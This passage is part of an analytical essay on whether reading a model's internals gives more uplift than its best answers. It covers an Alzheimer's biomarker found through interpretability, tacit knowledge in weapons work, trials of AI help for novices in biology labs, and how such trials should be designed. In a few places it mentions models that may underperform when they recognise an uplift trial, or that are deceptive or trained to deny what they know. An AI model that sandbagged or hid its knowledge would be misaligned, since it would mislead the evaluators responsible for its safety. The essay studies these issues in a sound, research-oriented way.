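| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

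Fragment length did better than guessing, which would score 0.5, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether it is better than methylation. The new group differed from the first in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis, which makes it a harder and more useful test than holding back some of the original 81. The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect neurodegeneration in general.

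Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how laboratories collected the data rather than the disease. Finding out will take laboratory experiments and more patients. Reading the model's internals can't settle the question, because a model will use any signal that helps it predict the diagnosis.

The researchers took only the topic of fragment length and some of the thresholds from the model's internals. When they plotted the hidden states, fragments of different lengths lay along a U-shaped curve with a distinctive shape near 167 base pairs. That is the usual length of DNA wrapped around one nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells store it, plus a short linking piece. Biologists already knew what 167 meant and which regions of the genome to examine, and cancer researchers had already used fragment length to look for tumours. The researchers set the weights in the final classifier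 using the patients' diagnoses.

Other researchers could have built the same classifier without examining the model's internals, since it needs only fragment lengths and diagnoses. They could also have shortened the fragments in Pleiades' input and watched its predictions change. Goodfire reports no comparison with this simpler method. But the companies' researchers hadn't planned to prioritize fragment length, and by their account nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's. The finding is actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense because it changed which hypothesis the companies tested. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* explains that Prima Mente had to choose among thousands of possible biomarkers before spending time in the laboratory.

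In *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, another of its pages, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that can be adapted to many tasks). The claim has had little independent assessment. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* summarises the work approvingly and puts the full Pleiades model's AUROC at 0.82 to 0.83, so the simple classifier is not clearly more accurate than the model, although doctors and biologists can examine it much more easily. The trade magazine GEN mentions the fragment patterns in an article about Pleiades, but the article relies on the company's figures and an interview with its co-founder.

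The classifier's medical usefulness depends on the alternatives. Blood tests for the protein fragment p-tau217 were already performing well in head-to-head comparisons at a 2024 conference, according to Alzforum's *Are Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Ready for Primary Care?* They were much better than doctors' clinical assessments at detecting the build-up of amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's. For now, the fragment-length finding is worth investigating, but it gives doctors no reason to change what they do.

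### Letting the model teach

In both cases, the researchers studied a model that couldn't describe what it had learned. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that language models make another approach possible. They propose that a model should teach people about itself and what it knows through conversation, keeping track of what the person understands, offering explanations without being asked, and adjusting them as the person learns. Been Kim, the first author, also worked on the chess study.

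Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a language model with AlphaZero's ability talks to a chess player and learns that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept under an invented name, designs puzzles for that player and answers questions about them. The invented name would help because, as Schut and colleagues point out, describing a new concept in existing words makes it sound like an old one. Kim and colleagues cite a technique that adds words to a model's vocabulary for this purpose, for example a word for what the model itself treats as a good answer.

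If such a tutor worked, it would count as part of the best elicited answer, because the player would learn through questions and replies. Players could also ask why their own move was worse, which the grandmasters in the chess study could not do. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move against AlphaZero and see its response, which wouldn't require access to the internals either.

A model may explain a skill in a way that has little to do with how it performs it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude describes the school method of addition but adds by other means. Similarly, a chess tutor trained on human books might give a fluent lesson on developing pieces and controlling the centre, but leave out the idea that made its own move strong, which is what made the model worth consulting.

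Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is less complete than direct inspection and a poor choice if the model may be deceptive. They suggest combining the two by changing a model's internals during the conversation and asking it to explain what happened. They also expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the lesson.

The three-phase chess test could still be used to compare teaching methods, since it tests players before and after they learn, whatever the method. One group could study puzzles chosen with the vectors, another random positions from AlphaZero's games, and a third could talk to a tutor. This would show whether reading the internals teaches people more than asking does. The four grandmasters' scores can't show this because all four learned the same way.

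### What the experts had to bring

The grandmasters had to work out what a few unlabelled examples had in common. They could do this because they already knew which move a strong player would normally choose, and could follow a long calculation to see why that move was worse. Schut and colleagues recruited only top players because they suspected that learning something new to human chess would require people at the frontier of human knowledge. They add that other learners may need to be taught differently.

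The Alzheimer's finding needed several kinds of expertise. Goodfire's researchers studied the model with Prima Mente's team, and Prima Mente's biologists had the laboratory to follow up the result. A person without that background would have seen only nine features related to length and a bend in a curve. Even with a plain-language explanation, a beginner would have had no particular reason to compare the bend with the length of DNA around a nucleosome, or to worry about how the blood samples had been handled.

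Both groups also needed a way to check what they had found. A chess program can play out a line in seconds and show whether the queen sacrifice works. The Alzheimer's researchers needed blood samples from people whose diagnosis they already knew, and 25 were too few for a firm answer.

Expertise also matters earlier, in noticing that a result is new. The bishop's detour to g5 surprised a grandmaster who expected it to go straight to e3. The importance of fragment length surprised researchers who expected methylation. A club player shown the same bishop move might accept it as another strong computer move and learn nothing useful for the next game.

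## Facts, skill and hands-on work in dangerous fields

The grandmasters already had the skill to use what they learned from AlphaZero's games. In a laboratory, a person who learns a new fact from a model must also get the materials and equipment to work, and there may be no written instructions for that. Arguments about whether AI could help someone make a weapon depend heavily on how much of the work requires this kind of hands-on skill, and so does the danger of anything a person might read from a model's internals.

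### Skill that nobody has written down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it.

The standard example in science is a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had copied the laser or were trying to. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one. In a later interview, Fetz and Collins add that people whose lasers looked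 right but didn't work had not spent time with people whose lasers did.

Some of what the visitors learned could be stated in one sentence. Collins told Physics Today that the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Visitors to a working laser saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built similar frames. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

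The source laboratories couldn't list such details because they didn't know which ones mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One group found this machining impossible, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. The laboratories also withheld information. Collins found that competing groups answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work.

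In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of the necessary skill would be lost, and a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon.

Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes what happened when other countries tried to copy the American design. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Excellent Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

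The Soviet comparison is imperfect because producing the nuclear material was a huge task in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Their interviews with American designers are stronger evidence. The weapons laboratories had put their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers still insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement.

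In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that well-funded state biological weapons programmes struggled because laboratory expertise is hard to pass from one group to another, and because secrecy and bad management disrupt the teamwork this expertise depends on. If she is right, giving would-be attackers more text would help them little.

Spinardi and MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter because a model can't state knowledge that nobody can put into words, but it might well supply a detail that experts never bothered to record.

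### The case that words cover more of the skill

By the end of 2024, the usual view was that language models added little to biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. It also pointed out that information alone is not enough to cause harm, because someone must still make, test and release something physical.

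Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, reply that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge. They list what makes a technical project succeed, drawing on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive and on past efforts to document how laboratories produce viruses. They argue that a language model can describe the elements on this list. They also report that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance in conversation on producing a known virus.

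The Norwegian is a counterexample to the claim that such work always needs a teacher. But he worked in chemistry, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The conversations are evidence of what the models wrote, and a beginner can still fail when following accurate instructions.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, there is more reason to worry about a model's answers and less about its internals, because guidance that a model gives when asked is not hidden knowledge.

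### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A randomised trial has since tested how much the answers help beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

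The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody gave them a protocol or showed them how the equipment worked. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

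The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict this share before the results came out. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| | With language models | Internet only |
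|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast of the whole group | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have a skill forget how hard it was to learn, much as the laser builders couldn't list what mattered. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could also be due to chance.

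Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and its other measures suggest some benefit. In a cell-growing task, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

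After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a beginner with language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, or no effect, and ranges from a lower success rate to one more than twice as high.

### What held the beginners back

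More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard. Growing cells requires sterile handling and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Someone who believes in the importance of tacit knowledge would expect beginners to fail where the work depends most on practised hands and eyes, but the results only partly fit that expectation. Brent and McKelvey could fairly claim the cell-growing result as support.

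Another core task depended more on information, because participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials. Far fewer people completed it than the researchers had expected. The language models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Wrong facts therefore caused part of the failure, and a more accurate model could correct them. An expert might have spotted the errors, but many beginners did not know enough to doubt the answer or ask a better question.

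Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which text does badly. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The beginners also didn't use the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed attempt may be the easiest way to get advice about it. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

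Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found the same weakness in work done entirely on a computer, where models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. Even so, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts with only the internet. This benefit was far larger than in the laboratory study, which suggests that much of it disappears at the bench, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

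These results probably reflect the models of 2025 better than current ones. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. After learning the results, Parry's forecasters expected 7% of beginners with language models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those are conservative forecasts, and Parry and colleagues note that scores on AI benchmarks have tended to exceed forecasts.

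Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warns in a commentary published by the testing organisation METR (2026) that the trial may underestimate what the models can do in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and other developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. He adds that the trial directly addressed only one danger, a beginner doing laboratory work otherwise beyond their ability. A study of expert teams working on something new would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

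### Groups that already have the skill

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) separates two ways in which AI could raise biological risk. The first, which is the only one the trial tested, is that general-purpose language models may spread knowledge to more people, including malicious ones. The second is that specialised biological design tools may raise the limit of what sophisticated groups can do.

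Anthropic has made a judgement related to the second. Its *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

Anthropic measures chemical and biological danger against two thresholds, which it explained most clearly in its September assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

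In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. But Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is how much a resource raises a person's chance of completing a task. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

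This is a company's assessment of its own product, and nobody can check it directly, because that would require making a weapon. The company has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a model it is about to sell, although a reputation for powerful models does attract customers. The assessment doesn't contradict the trial. The models in the trial were about a year older, and a well-resourced group can hire people with laboratory skills who can notice when a model is wrong.

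The danger Anthropic describes comes from ordinary use of the model without safeguards. So a skilled group can already get a good deal of help by talking to a very capable model, without reading its internals.

### What a readout could add

No published trial seems to have tested whether a readout from a model's internals helps people do laboratory work. Any conclusion about how much it would help must therefore be inferred from these studies and from tests of probes, features and translated activations.

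In a conversation, a person can describe what went wrong, show a photograph and ask what to try next. A long project produces many failures, and each one gives the model new information. A readout gives a topic, a value or a short description, with no advice about what to do when the next attempt fails. A reader could tell the model about each failure and read its activations again, but that would take most of the effort of asking for help, on top of the effort of doing the reading. The beginners in the trial often failed to get good help from models that reply in plain English, so they would probably get even less from a tool whose output they have to interpret.

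The value of a single fact depends on what else a group is missing. As an invented example, suppose a project needs both a particular fact and the skill to carry out the work, and a group has a 20% chance of finding the fact without help.

| | Chance of doing the hands-on work | Success without the fact | Success with the fact | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
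| Skilled group | 90% | 18% | 90% | 72 points |

The fact makes both five times as likely to succeed, but the beginner still almost always fails. A hidden fact should therefore matter most to a skilled group that lacks only that fact, and least to a beginner who lacks the skill. The laser builders were such skilled groups. They were competent physicists with the right equipment, and some had a machine that would have worked with a shorter wire. The same advice would not have helped someone who had never built a laser.

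The laser also shows why this situation may be rare. The builders working from diagrams didn't know that the wire was the problem, so they wouldn't have known to look for it in a model's hidden states. Finding a feature labelled "inductance", the electrical property that the long wire increased, wouldn't have shown them that their laser's inductance was too high. They could have described the laser to a good language model and asked why it didn't work, which is a much more natural way to look for a missing fact when nobody knows what it is.

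The model must also contain the fact. A language model learns mostly from text, and the published articles on the laser left out what builders needed. The model might still work out the answer from general physics, but that usually takes several steps of reasoning, which a model does better when it can write. Skilled groups are good at prompting this kind of reasoning because they know what to ask and can tell a sensible suggestion from a foolish one. The people best able to use a hidden fact are therefore also the most likely to get it by asking, which reduces the uplift that reading the model's internals could add.

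This last argument doesn't apply to models that can't hold a conversation. Nobody could ask Pleiades how it recognised Alzheimer's disease, and many of the specialised design tools that worry the Federation's participants don't answer questions in ordinary language either. If reading a model's internals ever gives a skilled group a dangerous fact it couldn't have got by asking, the model seems more likely to be one of these than a chatbot. The group would still need a way to test what it found, as Prima Mente did with its blood samples. If it only needed the model's predictions, it could run the model without reading its internals.

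## Estimating the uplift that internals would add

A skilled group that has a model's weights can question the model as well as read its hidden states, so what matters is how much the reading adds. For a given person, task and length of time, the added uplift is

added uplift = P(success | best elicited answers and internals) − P(success | best elicited answers)

Each P is the person's chance of completing the task with the resources listed after the bar. The person has ordinary reference material in both cases. Added uplift can be negative, because a readout can mislead the person and because reading internals takes time they could have spent asking more questions or practising.

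Published figures for "uplift" often measure something other than what internals would add. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the research organisation RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while a British government institute uses it for help with real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over another, a comparison that involves no people.

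### Why one plain answer is the wrong baseline

It is tempting to compare a readout with the first reply a model gives. That comparison mixes two effects:

gain over one plain answer = added uplift + gain from better elicitation

The second term doesn't depend on the internals. In one test by Cywiński and colleagues, the best readout scored 39 points more than the plain exchange. But the best text-only technique scored 97 out of 100, so adding a readout to it could have raised the score by at most 3 points.

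Even crude elicitation can make a large difference. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions used in *Thinking to Recall*, a Gemini model got 20.6% right without reasoning and 26.2% when Gekhman and colleagues replaced its reasoning with meaningless filler. Accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to fall, so finding the best elicited answer takes some trial and error. A team that puts far more work into its probes than its prompts will probably overstate what the probes add.

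### Ten facts and one pair of hands

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person needs all of ten facts to do a task, and that only one person in ten has the skill to carry it out. The best elicited answers supply each fact with a probability of 0.80, independently of the others, and adding the internals raises this to 0.85. The chance of having all ten facts is then 0.80¹⁰ (about 0.11) without the internals and 0.85¹⁰ (about 0.20) with them.

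| Source of the facts | Chance of each fact | Chance of all ten | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer to each question | 0.60 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Best elicited answers | 0.80 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Best elicited answers and internals | 0.85 | 19.7% | 2.0% |

Reading a model's internals can accurately be said to make success 1.8 times as likely, or to add 0.9 percentage points while 98 people in 100 still fail. Someone who thinks the practice is dangerous might report the first figure, and a sceptic the second. With the plain answers as the baseline, the multiple rises to 33, but reporting that would be misleading because most of the increase comes from asking better questions.

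The ratio and the difference measure different things. If 1,000 people attempt the task, using the internals adds about nine successes, raising the total from 11 to 20. If only three people attempt it, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 3.2% to 5.8%. How alarming these increases are depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would do, neither of which can be learned by studying the model. The ratio alone is particularly uninformative, because a negligible chance remains negligible when multiplied by 1.8.

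The result also depends heavily on how good the answers already are. If the internals raised the chance of having each fact from 0.50 to 0.55, the chance of having all ten would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. If they raised it from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of having all ten would rise from 35% to 60%. The second gain is much larger because a person with poor answers is usually missing several facts, so supplying one of them doesn't help much.

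Expertise changes the result in a similar way. An expert who can work out any one missing fact needs only nine of the ten, and has a 38% chance of getting enough facts from answers alone and a 54% chance from answers and internals together. Because the expert also has the practical skill, internals add about 17 points of uplift, nearly twenty times the average for the first group. The ratio of the two chances is lower, though, at 1.4.

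### When the facts are not independent

A model may have learned one subject thoroughly and another hardly at all, so that its facts come in groups. In the extreme case, a person gets either all ten facts or none, and the chance of getting all ten is 80% with answers and 85% with internals. If one person in ten has the skill, the chance of success rises from 8.0% to 8.5%. Success is much more likely in both cases than if the facts were independent, but the internals add only half a percentage point and make success 1.06 times as likely.

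Average accuracy can also hide the lack of one essential fact. Suppose a task requires ten facts, and the model's answers always supply nine of them but never the tenth. Average accuracy is 0.90, but nobody can complete the task from the answers alone. If a readout supplies the tenth fact half the time, the average rises only to 0.95, while the chance of having all ten rises from zero to 50%. If the readout never supplies it either, that chance stays at zero however accurate the other nine are. Evaluators therefore need to know which facts a readout adds, because average accuracy can't distinguish a harmless readout from one that makes the task possible.

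### A trial with a harmless task

The most direct way to measure added uplift is to give readouts to some people and not to others. A suitable task requires many facts and some practical skill, has a result that other people can judge, and does no harm if someone fails at it. One example is copying a historical pottery glaze. Participants would have the same few weeks, materials and kiln, and judges who don't know what help anyone received would compare the fired pots with an original.

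Researchers would assign participants at random to four groups.

| Group | Books and websites | Best elicited answers | Readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | No | None |
| Answers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Readouts | Yes | Yes | Real |
| Placebo | Yes | Yes | Shuffled |

The difference between the answers group and the reference group is the ordinary uplift from the model. The difference between the readouts group and the answers group is the added uplift.

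The placebo group gets readouts in the same format, but from questions about other glazes. Participants could spot readouts from unrelated subjects, since a potter would notice a feature for the Byzantine Empire. People may do better simply because an impressive display encourages them to think harder or ask more questions, and the placebo group would show how much of the gain comes from that. It would also allow blinding, since participants would know whether they have a readout but not whether it is the right one. The difference between real and shuffled readouts would not be a good measure of added uplift on its own, because a placebo that harms performance exaggerates the benefit of real readouts. When Cywiński and colleagues gave auditors irrelevant readouts, these often misled them.

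The answers group needs the best answers that a serious effort can produce, so the researchers should let the model reason freely, remove its refusals and let participants sample repeatedly. If a probe in the readouts group was trained on 500 labelled examples, the researchers should fine-tune the answers group's model on the same 500. Otherwise the trial would partly measure the value of the labels. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may underperform when it recognises an uplift trial, and raises this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Underperformance in the answers would make the internals seem more valuable, so the researchers should also test the model on the same questions in an ordinary setting.

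Equal time must include the time people spend learning to use the readouts, even if that takes a week. The trial should also recruit beginners and working potters and report their results separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends the same for studies of dangerous work. It argues that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more when they have specialists and advanced equipment.

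*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers also test the AI system alone. In this trial, the model could write its own glaze recipe. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them. A readout might seem useful only because it makes up for questions that a beginner failed to ask. If the model's own recipe is better than the readouts group's, the beginners mainly needed a better way to use the model's answers.

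The researchers would also have to choose a model and a glaze for which some facts can be read from the model's internals but are hard to elicit. Otherwise, the trial would almost certainly find no uplift. But this choice would make the result an estimate for a favourable case, and the uplift on an average task would probably be smaller.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 5% of people succeed with answers alone and 10% succeed with readouts as well. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

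n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10, and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a trial of a useless readout would still produce a significant difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or 435 people per group.

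Four groups of that size would need 1,740 people, or 3,480 if the researchers want equally firm answers for beginners and experts. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, who could each attend up to 156 hours of sessions. If 1,740 people each attended the full 156 hours, they would spend about 270,000 hours in total. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

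*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance level, 0.5% instead of 5%, for claims that a new effect exists. That would raise the required sample size from 435 to 738 per group.

A study needs far fewer people if it measures success in more detail. The table uses the same significance level and power for the example of the ten facts.

| What the researchers measure | With answers | With readouts too | People per group |
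|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of facts found | 8.0 | 8.5 | 91 |
| Share of people who find all ten | 10.7% | 19.7% | 252 |
| Share of people who complete the task | 1.1% | 2.0% | about 2,900 |

The figure of 91 assumes the facts are independent. Some people are better than others at finding facts of every kind, so the real number would be higher, but probably still well below 2,900. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise argues for measuring success at many points in a procedure rather than relying on one yes-or-no result. It also recommends recording how people use the system, which would be especially informative for readouts because a ruined pot doesn't show whether the potter ignored the readout or misread it.

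Counting the facts people find doesn't measure whether they can use them. A sensible plan would be to count facts in a moderately large trial, measure practical skill separately, and combine the two with a calculation like the one above. The combined estimate would depend on the assumption that people who find the facts are no more likely than others to have the skill, which is doubtful because an experienced potter probably also asks better questions.

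### What people have tested so far

No published randomised trial or developer evaluation seems to have compared how well people do at a practical task when given readouts from a model's internals with how well they do when given only its best answers. Such a study could easily be missed in the long documents that developers publish with their models. Researchers have used interpretability tools in auditing exercises, but an audit aims to find out something about the model, not to use its knowledge for another task.

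Studies that show people a model's internals usually test whether they understand them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour video sessions in which each participant got a tutorial, some practice and then 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic, looking for features associated with particular topics or with mistakes. The researchers deliberately kept the exercise open-ended, so participants could not succeed or fail at it. *VITAL* (2025) asked 58 people to judge pictures meant to show what parts of a vision network respond to. The study helps to identify clear pictures, but a person may understand a picture and still have no use for it.

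Developers run large trials of their models' answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Participants with a little relevant education wrote plans, with or without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used one. Amazon found plans with expert-level instructions in several areas, but could confirm a material improvement over public tools only for the radiological plans. The experts judged how likely each plan was to work, and nobody carried one out.

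Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, the improvement when people have the model from the start, from revisionist uplift, the improvement when they use it to revise a plan they have already written. The distinction would be useful for readouts, which are perhaps more likely to help with revision because someone with a nearly complete plan has a short list of gaps and candidates to check. Amazon measured revisionist uplift by comparing the same people's plans on the first and second days. No group revised its plans without the model, so that figure includes whatever people gain from a second day of work. In a trial of readouts, the placebo group could provide the missing comparison.

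### Cheaper estimates

Without a trial, the easiest way to estimate the uplift is to subtract the accuracy of the model's answers from a probe's accuracy. Some biases make this difference too large. The baseline is often weak, and the probe may learn part of the answer from its labels. A probe with several layers may even compute the target itself instead of reading it from the model, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out. A linear probe reduces this bias but also pushes the estimate down, because it misses anything the model encodes nonlinearly.

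A probe gap also doesn't translate directly into a gain for a person. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that a 40% advantage at ranking answers raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Using the 40% in the ten-fact calculation would greatly overestimate the uplift.

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know exactly what there is to find. But fine-tuning a model on one secret can leave unusually obvious traces. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues noticed that the readouts were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, so they retrained the models with at least ten times as many unrelated conversations as examples involving the secret. Still, a model picks up most of its knowledge over much longer and more varied training, and Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise that way to be more spread out inside the model and harder to find.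 Training a model to deny what it knows adds another bias, because it makes ordinary questions work unusually badly.

Expert forecasts cost even less, and can cover tasks that would be unethical to test. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts and language models playing the part of experts estimated how much AI would increase the risk from a type of ransomware attack. The human experts' estimates were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. This shows how much an estimate can depend on who makes it, though not which group was right. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected far more beginners to succeed than did, even though they had earlier studies of language models to learn from. Anyone forecasting the uplift from readouts would have no comparable record to use.

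Asking experts for the separate parts of the calculation, such as the chance of finding each fact, makes their assumptions easier to check, but it can also magnify their mistakes. If the true chance of finding each fact with answers is 0.75 and an expert says 0.80, the expert's estimate of the chance of finding all ten facts is 10.7% instead of 5.6%. This five-point error in the baseline is as large as the whole effect of the internals in the example.

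These estimates are most useful for deciding whether a trial is worth running. If careful elicitation can already get a model to state nearly everything a probe can read about a subject, a trial of readouts on that subject would probably waste money. A large gap between what the model states and what the probe reads would justify a trial, but it wouldn't show how much a person could do with the readout.

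### Training a model to state what a probe can read

Even a real advantage from reading a model's internals might not last. If a probe can score the model's answers, developers can use those scores as rewards to train the model to give high-scoring answers, and people could then get the knowledge by asking.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims in Gemma's answers with a web search, and the researchers used the results to train probes that read Gemma's internals to locate claims and predict which are false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring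 ones more likely.

The probes' scores contained information that Gemma's own judgements lacked. When the researchers sampled 256 possible retractions or corrections and chose the best, using the probes to choose gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to grade each one from 1 to 10. Scoring 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

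The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. So most of the improvement required using probes to read the model's internals while it answered, even though a user would see only text.

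The probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. The system replaced 22% of those it caught with correct claims and properly retracted another 36%, so only about one false claim in eight became a true one. A retraction removes the error but is little help to a potter who needs a temperature. The experiment is good evidence that training can use a model's internals to make it more accurate, but weaker evidence that training can get the model to state every fact a probe can recognise.

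Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training can reward only answers that the model produces, however good the probe is. In *Inside-Out*, on 9% of the questions the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first. If a model gives the right name once in a million attempts, it takes about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and training would need it to appear more than once.

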